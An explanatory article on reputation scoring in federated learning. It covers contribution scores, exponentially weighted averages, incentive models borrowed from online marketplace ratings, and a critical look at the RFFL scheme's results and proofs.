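# Reputation Scores for Federated Learning Clients and the Effects of Weighting Recent Rounds

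## How a client's record becomes a reputation

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that never leave their owners. A server holds the shared model. Many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the changes. The server merges those changes into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check directly whether a client did useful work. But it can score each client's update in every round and combine the scores into a running reputation. Many schemes average the scores, giving recent rounds the most weight, and use the result to decide who gets paid, who takes part in the next round and who has to leave. How quickly old rounds lose their influence affects all of these decisions.

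### One round, and why clients free-ride

The usual procedure for a round is federated averaging, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced. The server picks a fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) spells out the rest. Each client splits its data into small batches and, for each batch, moves the model's parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's errors. It then returns its update u (the trained parameters minus the ones it received) along with a weight n that reflects how much data it used. The server computes

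new model = old model + Σ nₖ·uₖ / Σ nₖ

so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100.

When training ends, every client downloads the same model, regardless of what it sent. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) analyzes how self-interested clients respond to this arrangement. In its model, a client pays a fixed price for each data point it collects, and its utility is the accuracy of the model it receives minus what it spent. Each additional point improves accuracy less than the one before, so a client working alone collects data until one more point would add less accuracy than it costs.

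Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when a federation gives every client the same model, only the client with the lowest cost contributes data at equilibrium. Suppose accuracy is 0.95 − 2/√m for m data points, a simple curve of the kind they use. Working alone, a client with a cost of 0.001 per point stops at 100 points, with an accuracy of 0.75, and a client with a cost of 0.008 stops at 25 points, with an accuracy of 0.55. In the federation, the second client gets the 0.75 model from the first client's data. One more point would add about 0.001 to its accuracy and cost 0.008, so it collects none, and the federation has only the 100 points that the first client would have gathered anyway. The proof assumes that data points are interchangeable between clients. Where clients hold different kinds of data, one client's points are a poor substitute for another's, so a collapse this complete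 is less likely, though clients still have an incentive to contribute less.

Their remedy is to tie the accuracy of the model a client receives to the data it contributed. This assumes that the server can count the data, but in an ordinary federation it sees only updates, which are easy to fake. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, list several methods used by free-riders, clients that take the shared model and contribute nothing useful. A free-rider can return the model it received, add a little noise to it first, or subtract two successive shared models and submit the difference as its own update. The server therefore needs a score it can compute from the update itself.

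### Scoring a single round

Suppose that the server holds a small test set. Write v(S) for the fall in test loss when the server builds the new model from the updates of group S alone. The cheapest test-based score is leave-one-out, which measures how much of the improvement disappears without client i:

LOO(i) = v(all clients) − v(all clients except i)

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures what client i adds to every possible group of the others. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, give it as

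φ(i) = (1/N) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

where N is the number of clients, the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. An equivalent recipe is to let the clients join one at a time in a random order, record how much client i adds on joining, and average over all orders.

Cosine similarity needs no test set. It compares the direction of client i's update uᵢ with the direction of the combined update u:

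cos(i) = (uᵢ · u) / (‖uᵢ‖ · ‖u‖)

The result is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

A made-up case shows how far these scores can disagree. Clients A and B hold nearly the same data and send the same update, (2, 0). Client C holds a different kind of data and sends (0, 1). The server adds the updates, giving (4, 1). A or B alone lowers the loss by 0.06, and C alone lowers it by 0.03. A and B together lower it by 0.07, C with either of them by 0.09, and all three by 0.10.

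| Client | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.24 |

Leave-one-out scores C three times as high as A because B makes up for A's absence. Based on their scores, dropping both A and B should lose the server 0.02, but it would actually lose 0.07. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism more generally, that leave-one-out overlooks interactions between datasets.

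The Shapley value avoids this error. A adds 0.06 when it joins first, 0.01 when it joins last, and either 0.01 or 0.06 when it joins second, which averages to 0.035. The three clients' values add up to the full 0.10. Interchangeable clients get equal scores, and a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero. The server has to evaluate one model for every possible group, which means 8 models for three clients and more than a million for twenty, so practical versions sample the joining orders and skip rounds in which the model barely improved.

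Cosine similarity takes little compute, but it gives C a low score for being different, even though C's update is useful. This problem recurs with skewed data, meaning data that differ in kind or amount from client to client. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) adds that cosine similarity ignores the size of an update and takes the combined update as its standard even when bad clients have helped to shape it. The paper also identifies a problem with scores that rely on a test set. If a federation uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that hides individual updates from the server, only the client itself can compute its leave-one-out score, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

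### From scores to a running average

Whichever score the server picks, a single round is weak evidence. Training is itself partly random, and so are the shortcuts for computing Shapley values, as *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes. Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, observe that noise can push even an honest client's score below zero in some rounds. The common response is to average over rounds. Write c(t) for a client's contribution score in round t and r(t) for its reputation after that round. The exponentially weighted average is

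r(t) = λ·r(t−1) + (1−λ)·c(t)

The history weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old reputation that the server keeps. The newest score gets the rest. Substituting the same formula for r(t−1), then for r(t−2) and so on, gives

r(t) = (1−λ)·[c(t) + λ·c(t−1) + λ²·c(t−2) + … + λᵗ⁻¹·c(1)] + λᵗ·r(0)

Each score counts λ times as much as the one after it. At λ = 0.8 the latest scores have weights of 0.20, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. At λ = 0.95 the weights start at 0.05 and shrink much more slowly. The weights, including λᵗ on the starting value r(0), always add up to 1. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced this method in 1959 as the geometric moving average, for monitoring industrial processes.

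A score's half-life is the number of rounds h after which its weight has halved. Setting λʰ = 1/2 gives

h = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

which is 13.5 rounds at λ = 0.95 and 3.1 rounds at λ = 0.8. These are rounds in which the client gets a score. If the server picks one client in ten each time and leaves the other reputations unchanged, a half-life of 13.5 scores lasts about 135 rounds of training.

The noise that survives the averaging follows from the same weights. Suppose that a client's scores scatter around a steady level with standard deviation σ, independently from round to round. The variance of a weighted sum of independent scores is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, here (1−λ)²·(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …). That series adds up to 1/(1−λ²), so the long-run variance is σ²·(1−λ)/(1+λ), and the standard deviation is

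σ · √((1−λ)/(1+λ))

This comes to 0.16σ at λ = 0.95 and 0.33σ at λ = 0.8. Montana State University uses λ for the weight of the newest value, so the same formula looks different there. These figures assume that errors are independent between rounds, which is optimistic because neighbouring rounds start from similar models. If the errors of successive rounds have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation falls geometrically over longer gaps, the remaining noise is 0.27σ at λ = 0.95 and 0.51σ at λ = 0.8.

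Averaging over rounds can make scores much steadier. If two clients have true average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, with independent, normally distributed noise (σ = 0.3), the worse client scores higher in a single round about 32% of the time. This falls to about 8% for averages with λ = 0.8 and about 0.2% with λ = 0.95.

A higher λ lowers the noise in a client's reputation but lengthens the delay before it reflects a change in behavior, so no single value minimizes both. If a client that has scored 1 in every round stops working and scores 0 from then on, its reputation after k rounds is λᵏ. At λ = 0.8 it drops below one third in the 5th round, and at λ = 0.95 only in the 22nd. The choice of λ also changes how soon, and how strongly, a client's effort today raises its reputation.

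The average fails to reveal some behaviour at any setting of λ. If a client's scores alternate between 1 and 0, its reputation eventually alternates between 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ). At λ = 0.95 these values are 0.51 and 0.49, so the client looks consistently mediocre. At λ = 0.8 they are 0.56 and 0.44, a wider range but still well above a cut-off of one third.

### Totals, windows and starting values

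A server can combine the scores in other ways. The simplest is to keep a running total or an average over all rounds so far. One scoring method that Pejo and colleagues tested averages a cosine-based score this way, giving every round equal weight. A server can also use a fixed window and take the plain average of the last W scores. *VARS-FL* (2026), a scheme for choosing clients, uses a window of five.

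| Method | Weight of a score from k rounds ago | Noise left in the average | Delay after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, divided by t rounds | 1/t, the same for every round | σ/√t | Grows with the length of the record |
| Window of W rounds | 1/W, then zero once k reaches W | σ/√W | At most W rounds |
| Exponentially weighted average | (1−λ)·λᵏ | σ·√((1−λ)/(1+λ)) | Half the gap closes in one half-life |

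A running total is the steadiest measure in the long run and the slowest to react. After 100 good rounds, a client could send useless updates for another 100 before its average score fell to half. If the total isn't divided by the number of rounds, it also favours the clients that have taken part the longest.

A window of W rounds and an exponentially weighted average are equally noisy when W = (1+λ)/(1−λ), so λ = 0.95 corresponds to a window of 39 rounds, λ = 0.8 to 9 rounds, and λ = 0.67 to 5 rounds. A window drops a bad round all at once, so a client's reputation can jump even when its behaviour has not changed. An exponentially weighted average avoids these jumps because old scores fade gradually, and the server needs to store only one number per client instead of W.

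A client's reputation needs a starting value, r(0), which has a lasting effect when λ is high. At λ = 0.95, r(0) still carries 60% of the weight after ten rounds and 8% after fifty. At λ = 0.8, it carries 11% after ten. If newcomers start at zero and λ is 0.95, an honest client with steady scores has only 40% of the reputation it deserves after ten rounds. Starting newcomers at 1 with the same λ lets a free-rider that scores nothing stay above one third for 21 rounds, and it can repeat this if it is able to rejoin under another name.

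The experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) shows this delay. Every client started with a reputation of 1.0, and λ was 0.9. From round 10 onwards, a fifth of the clients sent updates pointing the wrong way. Their reputations were below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Even with a score of zero every round, a reputation of 1.0 would have taken 12 rounds to fall below 0.3, so better detection could have removed only part of the delay. Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers sent honest updates for a while, and their reputations recovered only slowly. An honest client would recover just as slowly after a fault or a batch of bad data.

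There are ways to reduce the effect. Dividing r(t) by 1 − λᵗ corrects exactly for a start at zero. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) adds a warm-up phase to its average. Xu and colleagues start every client at zero but rescale the reputations after each round so that they add up to 1. This immediately removes the effect of the zero, but the scores from the first round, when the model is still close to random, then act as the starting value. Their influence fades only at the rate set by λ.

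### Reward, selection, exclusion, and what counts as fair

A server can use a client's reputation to set its reward, either in money or in the quality of the model the client gets back. It can also make clients with a good reputation more likely to join the next round, as in the schemes that *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) surveys. Finally, it can exclude clients whose reputation falls below a threshold. A milder form, soft exclusion, keeps the client but reduces its influence. *FLARE* (2025) does this by multiplying each client's weight in the merged model by its reputation, so a client at 0.3 counts one third as much as a client at 0.9 with the same amount of data.

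Errors matter more in some of these uses than in others. A payment that is too low in one round and too high in the next roughly evens out. An error that permanently excludes a client cannot be offset later, so a server that removes clients for good has more reason to use a steady average. When reputation determines selection, a client that the server stops choosing produces no new scores and cannot improve its reputation.

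Judging whether rewards are fair requires a definition. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, whose scheme also removes clients whose reputation falls too low, use collaborative fairness, the degree to which rewards rise with contributions. They measure it with the Pearson correlation between the list of contributions x and the list of rewards y:

ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

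where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. In their example three clients contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 put the clients in the right order but give the third only twice as much as the first, and the correlation is 0.9122. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 are proportional to the contributions, and the correlation is 1.0. In their experiments a client's contribution is the test accuracy it reaches by training alone, and its reward is the test accuracy of the model it ends up with.

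The measure is less strict than it appears in the example. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the correlation unchanged, so rewards of 101, 102 and 110 also score a perfect 1.0, although the third client receives only 9% more than the first. When every client gets the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero, so ordinary federated learning has no score. A high correlation shows that rewards follow contributions in a straight line, but the size of the differences needs a separate check.

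Other researchers use "fairness" for nearly the opposite goal, a model that performs equally well for every client. One method with this goal, q-FFL, gives extra weight in training to the clients on whose data the model does worst. Aiming for equal performance would mean giving more weight to the data of a small clinic with few records and unusual patients, so that the shared model works there too. Collaborative fairness would instead give the clinic a weaker model than a large hospital gets, because it contributed less. Xu and Lyu argue that equal rewards leave self-interested participants, such as competing banks, with little motive to contribute. That argument is weaker where the smallest contributors are those who most need the model and could not have contributed more.

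## How recency weighting changes sellers' effort in online markets

Online marketplaces had to decide how to combine ratings long before federated learning existed. In the early 2000s, eBay added up a seller's positive and negative ratings, and Amazon showed an average. Buyers could not examine the goods before they paid, so ratings had to help them avoid bad sellers and give sellers a reason to ship what they had advertised. Economists have since worked out how a seller's effort depends on the weight of old ratings, and much of the mathematics applies unchanged to a federated learning client whose reward depends on a running average.

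### What one good round earns

Take the simplest case, in which a client's reward in each round equals its reputation. Suppose that extra effort raises this round's score by one unit. With a history weight of λ, the client's reputation rises by 1−λ now, by (1−λ)·λ in the next round, by (1−λ)·λ² in the one after, and so on. If a payment one round from now is worth δ times as much as the same payment today, the extra unit earns

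(1−λ)·(1 + δλ + δ²λ² + …) = (1−λ)/(1−δλ)

The discount factor δ covers both impatience and the chance that the client leaves or the project stops before the next payment.

| History weight λ | Pay-off at δ = 0.99 | Pay-off at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

If δ is 1, the formula gives 1 for every λ below 1. A long memory delays the reward without shrinking it, so the loss in the table comes entirely from the delay. A client works until another unit of effort costs more than it earns. If that cost rises in proportion to the effort already made, a client with δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95 does about a third of the work it would do if paid immediately.

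Fan, Tan and Whinston (2005), in *Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management*, applied this reasoning to a seller who auctions the same item over and over. The bidders are new each time and know only the seller's past ratings. A rating is +1 if the seller ships what the listing promised and −1 if the seller ships something inferior, which is cheaper. The price is the item's value v multiplied by the seller's reputation. Because the price depends only on earlier sales, the pay-off has an extra factor of δ, and honesty is worthwhile when

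δ·v·(1−λ)/(1−δλ) > (c₁ − c₀)/2

where c₁ − c₀ is the saving from cheating. The saving is halved because cheating moves the score by two units, from +1 to −1. In one of their examples v is 1, the saving is 0.7 and δ is 0.95. The seller then stays honest at any λ below 0.97.

This condition does not depend on the length of the seller's record, which is the main advantage of the exponentially weighted average. In a lifetime average, each new rating matters less than the one before, so with the same numbers the seller is honest for 39 sales and cheats from the 40th onwards. eBay's running total has a similar weakness. Bidders never pay more than the item is worth to them, so as the total grows, another positive rating adds almost nothing to the price. Fan and colleagues proved that a seller with a large enough total gains by cheating at least once. eBay also displayed the number of negative ratings,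 which limits how often this works.

This analysis assumes that ratings are always correct and that bidders respond to a reputation in the same way whatever λ produced it. A short memory then has no disadvantage, so the smallest λ is best for an unchanging item. The smallest λ was no longer best when Fan and colleagues let the item's value vary from sale to sale. In simulations of 100 sales with evenly spread values, the λ that minimized cheating lay between 0.59 and 0.65. At lower values of λ, a seller can cheat on an expensive item and then restore their reputation with a few honest sales of cheap ones. When the simulation included an occasional very expensive item, cheating became much more common and no single λ controlled it well. A rule under which reputation falls faster than it rises did better.

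### The last rounds

The formula assumes that payments go on indefinitely. Training usually stops after a set number of rounds, and clients may know when. Suppose that δ is 1 and that a client's effort can affect only n more payments, counting the one for the current round. An extra unit of score then earns

(1−λ)·(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − λⁿ

At λ = 0.95 this incentive is 40% of a full unit when ten payments remain and 5% when only one does. At λ = 0.8 it is 89% and 20%. Over a long project the shortfalls add up to λ + λ² + λ³ + … = λ/(1−λ), which is 19 rounds' worth of incentive at λ = 0.95 and 4 at λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.95, the loss is small in a project of a thousand rounds but about a third of the total in a project of fifty.

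Fan and colleagues found the same pattern for a seller who plans to leave the market. Buyers don't know when the seller will leave, so they keep paying for a reputation that the seller no longer has any reason to protect. In their example, a seller with a λ below 0.63 cheats only in the last sale. At λ = 0.8, the seller starts cheating with two payments left, and at λ = 0.95, with twelve left.

A server that pays in money can correct for this with a closing payment of λ/(1−λ) times the client's final reputation. A unit of score earned with n payments left adds λⁿ to that closing payment, bringing the total paid for that unit back to 1. At λ = 0.95, however, the closing payment is 19 times the normal one, and clients have to believe that the server will make it.

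The incentive reverses if the client is rewarded only at the end, for instance with a final model whose quality depends on the client's final reputation. A unit of score from k rounds before the end then adds (1−λ)·λᵏ to that reputation. At λ = 0.8, the last round has a weight of 0.2 and the round twenty earlier has a weight of about 0.002, so a client that knows the schedule can do very little for most of the project and work hard in the final rounds.

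### The case for a longer memory

So far a short memory has looked better for effort in nearly every case. But a reputation with a short memory is also noisier, and a buyer who understands this will pay less attention to it. Suppose that clients' true average scores vary with variance τ², and that the noise in a single score has variance σ². Of a given difference in reputation between two clients, the fraction that reflects a real difference in quality is, on average,

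b = τ² / (τ² + σ²·(1−λ)/(1+λ))

where the second term in the denominator is the noise left after averaging. A buyer who pays for expected quality raises the price by b for each unit of reputation, so an extra unit of score earns b·(1−λ)/(1−δλ). With σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.1 the result is quite different from the earlier table.

| History weight λ | Response b | Pay-off at δ = 0.99 | Pay-off at δ = 0.9 |
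|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The best λ is now about 0.95 for the patient client and 0.86 for the impatient one. Counting only the latest score gives the patient client less incentive than any other weighting in the table, although it would be ideal if scores were exact.

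Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, modeled a site that shows the plain average of a seller's last W ratings, and looked for the window W that keeps the seller truthful over the widest range of conditions. The seller weighs the higher payment now from exaggerating an item's quality against the higher future payments that a better average brings. In this model, longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less so.

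Whether a longer window gives patient sellers more incentive depends on how buyers respond to ratings. If the price is proportional to the average rating, a longer window always weakens the incentive when δ is below 1, because each rating counts for less and its effect arrives later. If buyers instead knock a fixed amount off the price whenever the window contains any bad rating, one bad rating costs a seller with δ = 0.99 about 10 times that amount with a window of 10 and 40 times with a window of 50. For a seller with δ = 0.9, the loss rises only from 6.5 times that amount to 10.

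*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) examines which rating, out of a very wide class, gets the most effort from a worker. In its model, output is the sum of effort, ability and noise. Ability drifts over time but tends to return to its average, and nobody, including the worker, observes it directly. Employers see only the rating and pay in advance for the output they expect. Effort raises future pay because it makes the worker look more able. Employers anticipate this effort and allow for it, but a worker who slacked off would look less able than average.

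As Hörner and Lambert show, the worker's effort depends on how closely the rating tracks ability, multiplied by the discounted influence of today's effort on future ratings and divided by the rating's standard deviation. A longer memory makes that influence arrive later, but it can also make the rating more informative. If the rating has to be a single exponentially weighted average of output, effort is greatest when old results fade at a rate of

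κ·√r

Here r is the worker's discount rate divided by the rate at which ability returns to its average, and κ is the rate at which an employer who saw the raw output would discount old results to forecast well. The memory that maximizes effort is longer than the memory that gives the best forecasts when r is below 1, and shorter when r is above 1.

Hörner and Lambert's best rating adds together two exponentially fading records, one that fades at the rate κ and one that fades at the worker's discount rate. The second record can have a negative weight, so that good results raise the rating at first and lower it later. They compare this with employers who judge a manager against the previous year's results. An exponentially weighted average can't make past good results lower the rating, because all its weights are positive.

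They also found that adding noise to a rating always lowers effort, while combining different kinds of information can raise it. Suppose one measure shows only effort and another shows only ability. Employers who see both ignore the effort measure because they pay for ability, so the worker makes no effort. If employers see only the sum of the two measures, effort raises the worker's pay, which gives the worker a reason to exert it. These results assume normally distributed noise, a rater who commits to the rule in advance, and employers who pay exactly what they expect to receive.

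### Why a long record stops motivating

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about markets with full public histories. In their example, a firm deals with a new customer in each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses whether to trust it. If the customer trusts it, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. Otherwise, it earns 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort. Low effort therefore always earns the firm 1 more in the current period, and the customer wants to trust the firm only if high effort is more likely than not. Customers see all past public signals, but each signal is an unreliable indication of the firm's effort.

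The customers also believe that the firm might be a type that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can profit from that belief by imitating this type, and if it is patient enough, it does very well at first. Cripps and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the customers eventually become certain that the firm is ordinary, and both sides end up behaving as if the customers had known this from the start.

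The proof depends on the signals being noisy. If customers saw effort directly, one lapse would expose the firm, and fear of exposure could keep it honest permanently. With noisy signals, a lapse looks like bad luck. Once the record is long enough, a single bad signal hardly changes what customers believe, so the firm loses almost nothing by slacking off once. The same is true each time, so the lapses accumulate and eventually expose the firm.

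A lifetime average has the same problem, and Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' uncertainty, such as a firm whose type can change over time. Forgetting old scores can also renew uncertainty, because the newest score then keeps its weight however long the record is. Hörner and Lambert describe a 2011 result by Ekmekci in which a rating with a finite number of grades, which necessarily discards information, keeps the value of a reputation high after any history. But the theorem of Cripps and colleagues concerns the very long run and does not establish how soon a reputation fades, so a federated project of a few hundred rounds may finish before that happens.

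### Incentives near a threshold

All these benefits of effort depend on a slightly better reputation bringing a slightly better reward. But when every client above an exclusion threshold gets the same model or the same payment, extra effort benefits a client only if it might move the client above the threshold or keep it there.

With a cut-off of one third, λ = 0.95 and single-round noise of σ = 0.3, the reputation has a standard deviation of about 0.05. A client whose true average is 0.4 is 1.4 standard deviations above the cut-off, so a little more effort noticeably reduces its risk of exclusion. A client at 0.6 is 5.6 standard deviations above, so its risk is practically zero and would remain so even if it cut back a lot. A client far below the cut-off has just as little reason to try harder, unless it can improve enough to cross it. The cut-off therefore tends to push self-interested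 clients towards a reputation just high enough to be safe.

A shorter memory gives more clients an incentive to make an effort. At λ = 0.8 the standard deviation doubles to 0.1, and the client at 0.6 is only 2.7 standard deviations above the cut-off. But the client at 0.4, which deserves to stay, now falls below the cut-off in about 25% of rounds instead of 8%, so it will soon be removed if exclusion is permanent.

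A good rating can still include a cut-off. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) compares ratings that report some results exactly and lump others together. Lumping together everything below a cut-off produces the most effort when effort makes extreme results more likely, while lumping together the high results is better when effort makes extreme results less likely. A server that excludes clients below the threshold and pays those above it in proportion to their reputation uses something close to the first design, so clients above the threshold still earn more by raising their reputation.

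### Starting again under a new name

A client with a bad reputation may be able to abandon it by taking a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when new identities are easy to obtain, as they often are online. In their model, many players meet repeatedly at random. Players have finite lives, occasionally make mistakes, and can return under a new name at any time.

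Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they accept poor treatment from established players until they have a good record of their own. A cheat who returns under a new name then has to go through the same treatment again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

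The same limit applies to any penalty a server might design. If new identities are free, a client can always start over, so the most it can lose is the difference between its present prospects and a newcomer's. Suppose that reputation is an exponentially weighted average, pay equals reputation, newcomers start at zero and honest work scores 1. After k rounds, an honest newcomer's reputation is still λᵏ short of 1, so without discounting its total shortfall is again λ/(1−λ) rounds of full pay, or 19 at λ = 0.95 and 4 at λ = 0.8.

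An established client that abandons a reputation of 1 loses the same amount. The largest possible penalty for cheats therefore equals the loss imposed on honest newcomers, and the server can't raise the penalty without raising that loss. Starting newcomers at 0.5 halves both. It also lets a client that stops working leave after one half-life, when its reputation has dropped to 0.5, and return under another name with the same score.

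Fan and colleagues treat a planned change of identity as a final date that only the seller knows, which brings back the problem of the last rounds. They doubt that marketplaces would want to charge for new accounts, because this would also put off honest newcomers. They favour free pseudonyms that a person cannot replace, an idea they credit to Friedman and Resnick. A federation of hospitals or banks that have signed contracts with each other already has this protection, but a project that accepts updates from any phone does not.

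### From sellers to clients

The pay-off formula applies whenever rounds repeat, the reward follows the running average and the participant cares about later payments. Federated learning can meet all three conditions. Its scores are also noisy, so the argument for a longer memory applies there too, as does the risk that a lifetime average will stop responding to new behaviour.

The discount factor has to cover the time between a client's payments, which may not be the time between rounds. Suppose the server picks each client for one round in ten and pays it only then. A client with δ = 0.99 per round has a discount factor of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, from one payment to the next. At λ = 0.95, an extra unit of score earns it roughly 0.36, whereas the formula with δ = 0.99 would give 0.84.

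Online marketplaces and federated learning differ most in how prices are set. In a marketplace, buyers decide what a reputation is worth, so a rating can influence the seller only through buyers' beliefs. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) suggests that the best rating ties the market's wage to a measure of effort as closely as consistent beliefs allow. A federated server does not have this restriction because it can announce a payment rule and apply it. It could pay a full unit for each unit of reputation even when the scores are noisy, though it would then reward luck as well as work. Hörner and Lambert's argument for hiding information from employers is therefore much weaker when the server sets the reward and can pay for measured effort directly.

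A seller controls the quality of a shipment much more than a client controls its score. A test-based contribution score depends on what the other clients sent and how much the model can still improve. If the server uses raw falls in test loss, everyone's scores shrink as training converges, and an average that favours recent rounds will lower the reputation of clients whose effort hasn't changed. Comparing clients only within the same round avoids most of this problem.

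None of these models covers a client that aims to damage the shared model. Such a client benefits from the attack itself, so losing future pay deters it only if it values that pay more than the harm it can do. Against poisoning, λ matters because it affects how quickly the server reduces the attacker's influence.

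## RFFL, which removes clients whose average score falls too low

An attacker may not care about future pay, but it can still lose its place in the federation. RFFL (Robust and Fair Federated Learning) uses one reputation both to remove clients and to decide how good a model the others receive. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Building a Robust and Fair Federated Learning System*, introduced it, and their 2021 workshop paper, *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, revised it. In each round of the 2021 version, the server does the following:

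1. It scales every update to the same length, so that no client gains influence by sending larger numbers, and adds the updates together, weighting each by its client's reputation.
2. It scores each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and this combined update.
3. It updates each reputation with a history weight of λ = 0.95.
4. It permanently removes any client whose reputation is below 1/(3N), where N is the number of clients.
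5. It sends each remaining client part of the combined update. The client with the highest reputation gets all of it, and a client with half that reputation gets half of the entries, starting with the largest.

The reputations of the remaining clients add up to 1. If ten clients start out equal, each has a reputation of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.033. A client whose reputation falls below the threshold keeps its current model and trains alone from then on. The 2020 version used λ = 0.8 and combined the updates without scaling them.

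### Accuracy and fairness

Xu and Lyu tested RFFL with 5 to 20 clients on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object), and two text datasets, MR and SST (film reviews). They divided the data in three ways: equal shares, shares whose sizes follow a power law so that some clients hold far more than others, and shares with an uneven mix of classes. They compared RFFL with federated averaging (FedAvg) and with CFFL, RFFL's predecessor. As *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) explains, CFFL also isolates clients with a low reputation, but it scores updates on a validation set, which RFFL does not need.

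The table shows the clients' average test accuracy, in percent, and fairness, measured as the correlation between a client's accuracy when training alone and its final accuracy. The image experiments used ten clients and the review experiments used five.

| Data and split | Alone | FedAvg | CFFL | RFFL | Fairness, FedAvg | Fairness, CFFL | Fairness, RFFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, equal | 91 | 93 | 90 | 96 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
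| MNIST, power law | 88 | 92 | 85 | 95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, uneven classes | 53 | 53 | 34 | 73 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, equal | 46 | 48 | 39 | 61 | −0.43 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, power law | 43 | 47 | 35 | 59 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 31 | 32 | 22 | 35 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| MR, power law | 47 | 51 | 44 | 57 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| SST, power law | 31 | 33 | 31 | 35 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

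RFFL has the highest accuracy in every row and the highest correlation in all but two. But when clients have equal shares, they contribute about the same, so the correlation mostly reflects chance.

The FedAvg figures are also odd. Under FedAvg, every client downloads the same model, so the average client and the best one should have equal accuracy on a common test set. But on MNIST with uneven classes, the FedAvg clients average 53% and the best reaches 93%, almost the same as when they train alone. The figures are probably for models that the clients had trained further on their own data, in which case they would understate how well FedAvg can perform.

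The 2020 paper reached the opposite result on accuracy. With five clients and equal shares of CIFAR-10, its best FedAvg client reached 56% and its best RFFL client 49%, compared with 47% and 57% in the 2021 paper. RFFL's fairness correlations should depend on the accuracies, yet the two papers print identical correlations for five clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These correlations therefore can't be used to judge how changing λ from 0.8 to 0.95 affected fairness.

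*CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) points out another weakness of the correlation, which is that it can be perfect even when a client loses accuracy by collaborating. If two clients reach 60% and 80% alone but 70% and 70.1% together, the correlation is 1, although the better client has lost 9.9 points. RFFL's clients rarely lost accuracy, but their gains were uneven. In a 2020 test with power-law shares of MNIST and two free-riders, the weakest client went from 72% alone to 86%, and the strongest from 94% to 95%. The correlation across all ten honest clients is 0.93, yet the client that contributed least gained most. All ten reached 97% with FedAvg, so even the largest contributor did better without graded rewards.

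Xu and Lyu also try to prove that every remaining client's model converges to the server's, which would mean that the differences in reward eventually disappear. The printed proof fails because it multiplies the learning rates (training step sizes) of successive rounds where its inequality requires adding them, and the sum does not shrink to zero.

### Why removal is so fast

In the attack tests, two attackers joined ten honest clients with equal shares of MNIST. When the attackers multiplied their updates by arbitrary numbers, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, while RFFL's honest clients reached 92–94%. However, honest clients with the same shares reached 92–93% by training alone. RFFL therefore kept the attackers from doing damage, but the test can't show that the honest clients gained anything from each other.

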